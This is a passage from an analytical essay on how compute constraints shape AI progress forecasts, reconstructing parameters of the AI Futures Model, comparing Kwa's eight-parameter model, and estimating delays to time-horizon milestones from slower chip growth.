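The weight on compute, *a*, follows from another of the model's figures. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times as fast. Since the ceiling of a CES function is a^(1/ρ),

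a = 15^(−0.155) ≈ 0.66.

This weight is almost exactly the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending. With it, ten times the experiment compute multiplies throughput by 2.6, and a hundred times the coding labour doubles throughput. The model's developers give factors of about 2.5 and 2, so the reconstruction is probably close.

| Coding labour | After the parallel penalty | Throughput | Throughput with Cobb–Douglas |
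|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 7.0 | 23.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 15 | No ceiling |

Multiplying today's coding labour by a hundred million would still leave research less than halfway to the ceiling, so research's weak response to extra labour matters sooner than the ceiling does.

The same function gives a rough comparison with AI 2027. A superhuman coder (SC) supplies 30 times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast. The parallel penalty applies to the number of coders but not to their speed, so effective coding labour rises by a factor of 30 × √30 ≈ 164, and throughput by a factor of about 3.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a multiplier of 5. The two figures are fairly close, and better coders would also help a little with research taste, which would raise the 3.8.

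The effect is small for present-day AI. The model's median assumption is that AI multiplied coding labour by 1.8 at the start of 2026. The parallel penalty reduces this to 1.34, and throughput rises by 10%. If AI now multiplies coding labour by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own output, research goes about 26% faster.

These numbers depend on researchers' opinions. The developers asked them how much a tenfold change in compute would affect their work and what they could do with unlimited coding labour. The 90% interval for the ceiling runs from 2 to 201. At the low end, automating all coding could at most double the pace of research, while at the high end compute would hardly constrain research before ASI.

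The model also divides compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A real company would move chips to where they helped most, and would probably give more to experiments once coding became abundant. The developers considered modelling this but found it hard to define the best split, because a company that wants the strongest model by a certain date should put all its compute into experiments first and then switch entirely to training.

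### Research taste multiplies the experiments

Research effort in the AI Futures Model is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Taste is outside the CES function, so a shortage of chips never reduces the benefit of better taste. If taste doubles, the company learns twice as much from every experiment, whether it has a thousand chips or a million. This modelling choice matters more than any other in the model for how much compute limits progress. Lifland's reason for it is that faster coding leaves a company waiting for chips, whereas better taste lets it learn more from the chips it has.

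The model gives researchers at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, close to the 3.25 in AI 2027's survey. AI systems replace researchers with worse taste than their own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. At first AI replaces only the weakest researchers, so the average rises slowly. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as the AI improves. A simple average probably undervalues the best people, because they also set the direction for the others.

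To estimate how quickly AI's taste will improve, the developers looked at how fast AI had moved from median to top human performance in other fields. By their median figures, taste grows as effective compute to the power 0.248. Going from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile then takes

3.7^(1/0.248) ≈ 195

times the effective compute.

This pattern is much less certain beyond the human range. If it held there, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times the median's taste. The model does set an upper limit on taste, and a survey of 12 people suggested that the gains are fairly even between good researchers and the best. But the survey relied on people's impressions of their colleagues, which can't show how much better any researcher could be.

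Taste may also depend on chips, because researchers develop it partly by running experiments and seeing which ones work, and some of what they learn becomes obsolete as methods change. If AI systems learn in the same way, a company that can run only a few large experiments will also improve its taste slowly. The AI Futures Model ties taste to effective compute, which better software can raise indefinitely, rather than to the number of experiments the AI has seen.

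### When better taste is enough

A taste-only singularity is a software intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips and no better coding. AI with better taste improves software faster, the better software produces AI with still better taste, and each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. (The definition ignores the limits on taste, so the acceleration couldn't really continue forever.)

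Whether doublings of software efficiency speed up depends on two numbers. The first, m, is how many times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once. The second, β, is how many times the company's accumulated research effort has to double for efficiency to double once. If m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

AI Futures Project's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. Doubling taste takes 1 / 0.248 ≈ 4 doublings of software efficiency. These require accumulated effort to grow by a factor of

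2^(0.315 / 0.248) ≈ 2.4.

With researchers who are twice as effective, each doubling takes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 times as long as the last, so in the median case better taste alone doesn't produce an explosion.

The uncertainty is large enough that 38% of simulations do have a taste-only singularity. In 17%, the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027's model. With β at its median, the result would change if AI needed less than 64 times the effective compute, rather than 195 times, to get from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile. Those figures differ by about a factor of three, and the developers had to infer this quantity from other fields.

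Compute affects this result even though the definition holds chips fixed. The developers chose β to fit past software progress, in a simulation that begins in the early or mid-2010s. To do so they had to know how fast research effort had grown, and that depends on how much credit experiments get. Suppose experiment compute tripled every year and coding staff doubled, which is close to the group's figures for recent growth. With the weights above, research effort grew by a factor of

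3^(0.66 × 0.65) × 2^(0.34 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

a year. A forecaster who counted only labour, with the same parallel penalty, would put the growth at 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4. The same software progress would then seem to have taken much less effort, and β would come out at about 0.19 instead of 0.315. Since 0.19 is below 0.248, each doubling would take 16% less time instead of 20% more.

Leaving experiment compute out of the historical fit can therefore turn the median case into an explosion. The size of the effect depends on how fast staff numbers grew. If labour also tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, β would fall only to about 0.26, and each doubling would take roughly the same time.

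A simulation without a taste-only singularity can still have a fast takeoff, because the company keeps receiving chips and AI coding keeps improving. With Lifland's parameters, 26% of simulations get from AC to ASI in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years. The median simulation takes about five years, and in some the explosion stalls until much more compute arrives.

The simulations with early dates also tend to have faster takeoffs. The same assumptions that make coding easy to automate make taste improve quickly, and the developers added further correlations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of compute by then, which he thinks could make takeoff extremely fast.

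### What Lifland adds by hand

Lifland forecasts a faster takeoff than the model does. He raises the chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%.

One of his two main reasons is that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could shift towards research that needs a lot of thinking and coding but few chips, whereas the model keeps the mix of projects fixed. This shift would lower the weight on compute in the throughput equation. If the weight fell from 0.66 to 0.5, the ceiling on gains from coding would rise from 15 to nearly 90, but a hundred times the coding labour would still speed up research only 2.9 times, compared with 2 times at the original weight.

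His other reason is that AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and he attributes the large change in the three-year figure to this. The shift towards labour-heavy research can therefore account for only a modest part of his adjustment. That seems reasonable, because projects that need few chips may also be less valuable, and companies already have a reason to look for them.

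He adjusts his timelines in the other direction, moving his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expects the model to contain mistakes he hasn't found and partly because a shortage of data could slow progress. Kokotajlo wants to look more closely at how long experiments take when run one after another, since the model treats the supply of experiment compute as the bottleneck.

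### METR's eight parameters

Kwa built his model because he found the AI Futures Model too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last can move its forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

The growth rate of software efficiency, S, in his model is

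(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β).

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do 90% of the tasks, each remaining one gets ten times as much human labour. Kwa assumes the automated tasks never cause delays and that no task can replace another. The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

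Human labour therefore always limits the gains from AI labour in Kwa's model, whereas in the AI Futures Model it stops mattering and compute becomes the limit. Kwa's model combines the labour and compute terms by Cobb–Douglas, so the contribution of each is uncapped. Kwa guesses that labour's share of the combined exponent, α / (α + ζ), is between 0.12 and 0.35, which gives compute an even larger role than in the AI Futures Model.

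Most simulations reach 99% automation in the early to mid-2030s. The note puts the median at mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

Most of that growth comes from compute, if we take the midpoints of Kwa's ranges (α ≈ 0.21 and ζ ≈ 0.69). He projects that compute will grow about a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035, which contributes a factor of 1,000^0.69 ≈ 117. If automation rises from 37.5% to 99.9% over the same period, human labour on each remaining task grows 625-fold, but this contributes a factor of only 625^0.21 ≈ 3.9. Hiring more people adds another factor of about 1.75. Multiplying the three gives about 800, well inside Kwa's range.

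So most of the speed-up comes from new chips. This helps explain why Kwa found that changing labour's share hardly changed the predicted date, and it makes the forecast depend on those chips arriving. He says any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. But one of his examples of a wall is a slowdown in the growth of compute and staff around 2030, so his prediction doesn't cover the most obvious way compute could constrain progress.

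Kwa defends Cobb–Douglas by arguing that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. The table of coding labour partly supports this. On fixed chips, the two functions give 2.2 and 2.0 if labour after the parallel penalty grows tenfold, and 4.8 and 3.5 if it grows a hundredfold. The defence doesn't extend to the AI Futures Model after AC, because AI then does all the coding, and labour can grow by much more. Kwa presents his model as a model of timelines only. It doesn't represent research taste separately, so it can't produce a taste-only singularity.

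His date is not independent support for the AI Futures Model either. He based his equations on that model and describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken partly from other forecasts. He also could not test his own model against past data, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

### Updates during 2026

In 2026, the AI Futures forecasters looked for better evidence than time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), they said that a solid trend in coding uplift (how much more productive AI makes programmers) would be a significantly better guide to AC. They also suggested looking at revenue, for instance whether AI coding products were about to earn more than all human software engineers combined.

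Lifland told AXRP that METR's tasks had become nearly too easy for the best systems, and that uplift is hard to measure because few programmers will now work without AI for an experiment. He also said he now puts about 90% probability on superexponential growth in time horizons, twice as much as in the original AI 2027 forecast. This makes his forecast dates earlier by changing the assumed capability trend, not the supply of chips.

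In August, AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue to the AI Futures Model as new ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The part of uplift above 1 grows steadily, so if AI now makes coders 1.8 times as productive, the next doubling takes them to 2.6 times and the one after that to 4.2. The group expects the doublings to get faster as AI approaches full automation of coding.

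These additions change the estimate of how capable an AI has to be, but not the estimate of how much research a given stock of chips allows. They can still affect the compute limit indirectly, because if AC needs less effective compute, it arrives earlier and the company begins the takeoff with fewer chips.

A November 2026 post from AI Futures Project is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. This is a large shift from December 2025, when Lifland gave only about a 10% chance of AC by mid-2027. Most of the shift probably reflects faster progress in AI capabilities. A different treatment of experiment compute could hardly account for it, because adding experiment compute to the model had delayed the superhuman coder by only about a year.

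## What happens to the forecasts if compute grows more slowly?

Slower growth in compute would delay AI progress in two ways. Companies would train smaller models than the old trend allowed, and researchers would run fewer experiments, so software would improve more slowly too. A forecaster who counts only the smaller training runs will underestimate the delay.

Suppose that a company keeps the same researchers and that its research input is proportional to compute^0.4. Ten times the compute then gives about 2.5 times the research input, which is also how experiments respond to extra chips in the AI Futures Model. If compute grows fivefold a year, research input grows by a factor of

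5^0.4 ≈ 1.9

a year. If compute only doubles each year, the factor is 2^0.4 ≈ 1.3. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, has a similar exponent of 0.5. Compute in that model doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year.

If software efficiency triples every year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth then slows to a doubling each year, software growth eventually falls in the same proportion as the growth of research input, to a factor of about 1.6 a year. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.6 = 3.2-fold a year, and progress that used to take one year takes 2.3 years. If software efficiency kept tripling regardless, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and the same progress would take 1.5 years.

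Slower compute growth affects software progress gradually, because the company keeps its old chips and is still adding new ones, so it takes time for its experiments to fall short of what is needed as ideas get harder to find. The Jones equation with λ set to 1 implies that, in this example, software efficiency still grows 2.3-fold a year after one year of slower compute growth and 1.9-fold a year after three. For the first year or two, then, most of the delay comes from smaller training runs.

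The two effects are harder to separate if new algorithms work best in large models, because a company with smaller training runs then also gains less from those algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially.

### Trends that assume more chips

Anyone who extends a capability trend over time assumes that compute will keep growing as it did in the past, even if they never mention compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave a simple example that started from a time horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's model o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one month of work is about eight doublings away, so AI should reach it

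8 × 218 / 365 ≈ 4.8 years

after o1's release. METR called this extrapolation naive. It expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. But a reader who expects fewer chips can't adjust the calculation directly, because the only inputs are a horizon and a doubling time.

A recent trend may also include growth that can't last, such as the surge in reinforcement learning that Kokotajlo thinks sped up horizon growth from 2024. According to the post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post expects that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027.

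### How much later would long time horizons arrive?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put compute into the trend explicitly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their main relationship is

horizon growth = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency),

with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimated the 0.454 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. It means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Because software progress in their main model depends only on experiment compute, halving the growth rate of all compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

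One forecast bases future compute on spending projections that OpenAI had made by September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast has AI reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would have. The delay is longer at 80% because AI is further from that milestone when the slowdown begins, and each remaining doubling of the horizon takes longer.

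The same equation gives the delay if software progress doesn't depend on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that software efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. For the horizon to double every seven months, training compute must then have grown about 3.9-fold a year. Halving its growth rate would leave a factor of √3.9 ≈ 2 a year. If software efficiency kept growing 3.5-fold, the horizon would grow at a rate of

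0.454 × (ln 2 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.88

a year, which is a doubling every 9.4 months. The middle row of the table uses the paper's appendix on human researchers, in which halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

| What software progress depends on | Doubling time after the slowdown | Delay to a milestone five doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute only | 14 months | 35 months |
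| Experiment compute and human researchers | 13 months | 29 months |
| Neither, so it continues as before | 9.4 months | 12 months |

The indirect effect therefore accounts for up to two thirds of the delay. The top row probably overstates this effect for milestones soon after the slowdown, because the model leaves out the time software progress takes to adjust. The paper puts the adjustment time at months, or slightly longer after a slowdown. The adjustment takes years if research responds to compute as weakly as in the 0.4 example.

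The software estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. The recent pace of horizon growth is a more serious problem for the model. For horizons to grow tenfold a year with a coefficient of 0.454, effective compute would have to grow

10^(1/0.454) ≈ 160-fold

a year, compared with about 14-fold on the older trend. Nobody reports anything close to that acceleration in companies' chips. Either software has been improving much faster, or reinforcement learning has lengthened horizons in a way that the two model families couldn't reveal. In both cases horizons depend less closely on the growth of total compute than the paper assumes.

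The delays could also be longer than in the main results. The Llama and Qwen data give weak evidence that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allow for this, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. A model with diminishing returns needs more compute to reach a given horizon, so more of the growth in compute has to happen after the slowdown.

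### When might compute growth slow?

Compute growth at the leading companies had not slowed by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, about 4.5 times as many, and that Anthropic went from about 209,000 to more than a million over the same year.

OpenAI and Anthropic could grow this fast partly because they were taking a larger share of the world's chips. The global stock only tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the two companies together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. If they start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the global stock triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Growth at this rate would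 therefore reach its limit around 2030, or earlier if other large developers also increase their share.

After that, the leading companies' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Slowing from fourfold to threefold growth lowers the growth rate by about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, which would change most forecasts only modestly. But global compute has tripled because the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. If that spending stopped growing, the growth rate of compute would fall much further, although the stock of chips would still increase for years.

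Construction also takes longer at larger scales. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, a very large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. On these estimates, a company that would otherwise have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would get it around 2035.

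This forecast may be too pessimistic. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow only half as fast as forecast. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI then planned to triple its spending in 2026. OpenAI's projections show some slowing after that. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

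Anthropic has also ordered far more compute than it now uses. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion at an annual rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. A contract with SpaceXAI accounts for more than a third of that, and either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

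A slowdown in compute growth that starts in 2028 or later hardly affects a forecast that coding will be fully automated in 2027, but it matters much more if automation takes until the mid-2030s. AI Futures Project says slower growth in compute and staff in later years stretches out the late end of its forecast range. Slower input growth also accounted for about one year of the revision to its median since *AI 2027*.

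### How research could be squeezed while compute grows

A company's total compute can grow quickly while its researchers get few of the new chips. Suppose the total triples in a year, but the share serving customers rises from 27% to 60%. The compute left for everything else grows by a factor of only

3 × 0.40 / 0.73 ≈ 1.6.

With the exponent of 0.4, research input rises by 22% instead of 55%.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of the compute bill that went on serving customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated part of this split. The figures for training, research and internal use include Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, so compute for experiments may have grown more slowly. Anthropic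 doesn't disclose how it divides its chips, but it reports that customers wanted more compute than it had. It seems to have protected research and training even though serving more customers would have brought in more revenue.

Large training runs can also take chips away from experiments. Epoch AI notes that a company whose total compute grows more slowly could still make its training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving them a larger share. If final training runs start at 10% of research and development compute, close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, and the total doubles every year, this growth would raise their share to 25% after one year and 62.5% after two.

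| | Total | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After one year | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After two years | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| After three years | 8 | 12.5 | impossible |

Compute for experiments stops growing in the second year, while training runs still appear to be growing at the usual rate. A forecaster who tracks only the size of published models would notice the slowdown a year late. By then, software progress would already be losing the growth in experiment compute that supports it.

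### Moving chips back to research

A company that ran short of compute for experiments could reassign chips that serve its customers. According to figures for early 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending already went to training, research and internal use. Moving the rest to these uses would increase their compute by a factor of at most 1 / 0.66 ≈ 1.5. The same calculation for OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a factor of about 1.4.

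A one-off 1.5-fold increase in compute equals three months of growth when compute grows fivefold a year, and seven months when it doubles each year. A company could use the extra chips to get through a brief shortage, but they wouldn't make up for several years of slower growth.

Some of the chips may also be unavailable for research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control this compute well enough to redirect it. This compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

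The best time for such a move would be the start of an intelligence explosion, when a few months of faster research might be worth more than any revenue. Even then, with the exponent of 0.4 and the same labour, 1.5 times the compute would raise research input by only about 18%, and the company would lose the income it would use to buy its next chips.
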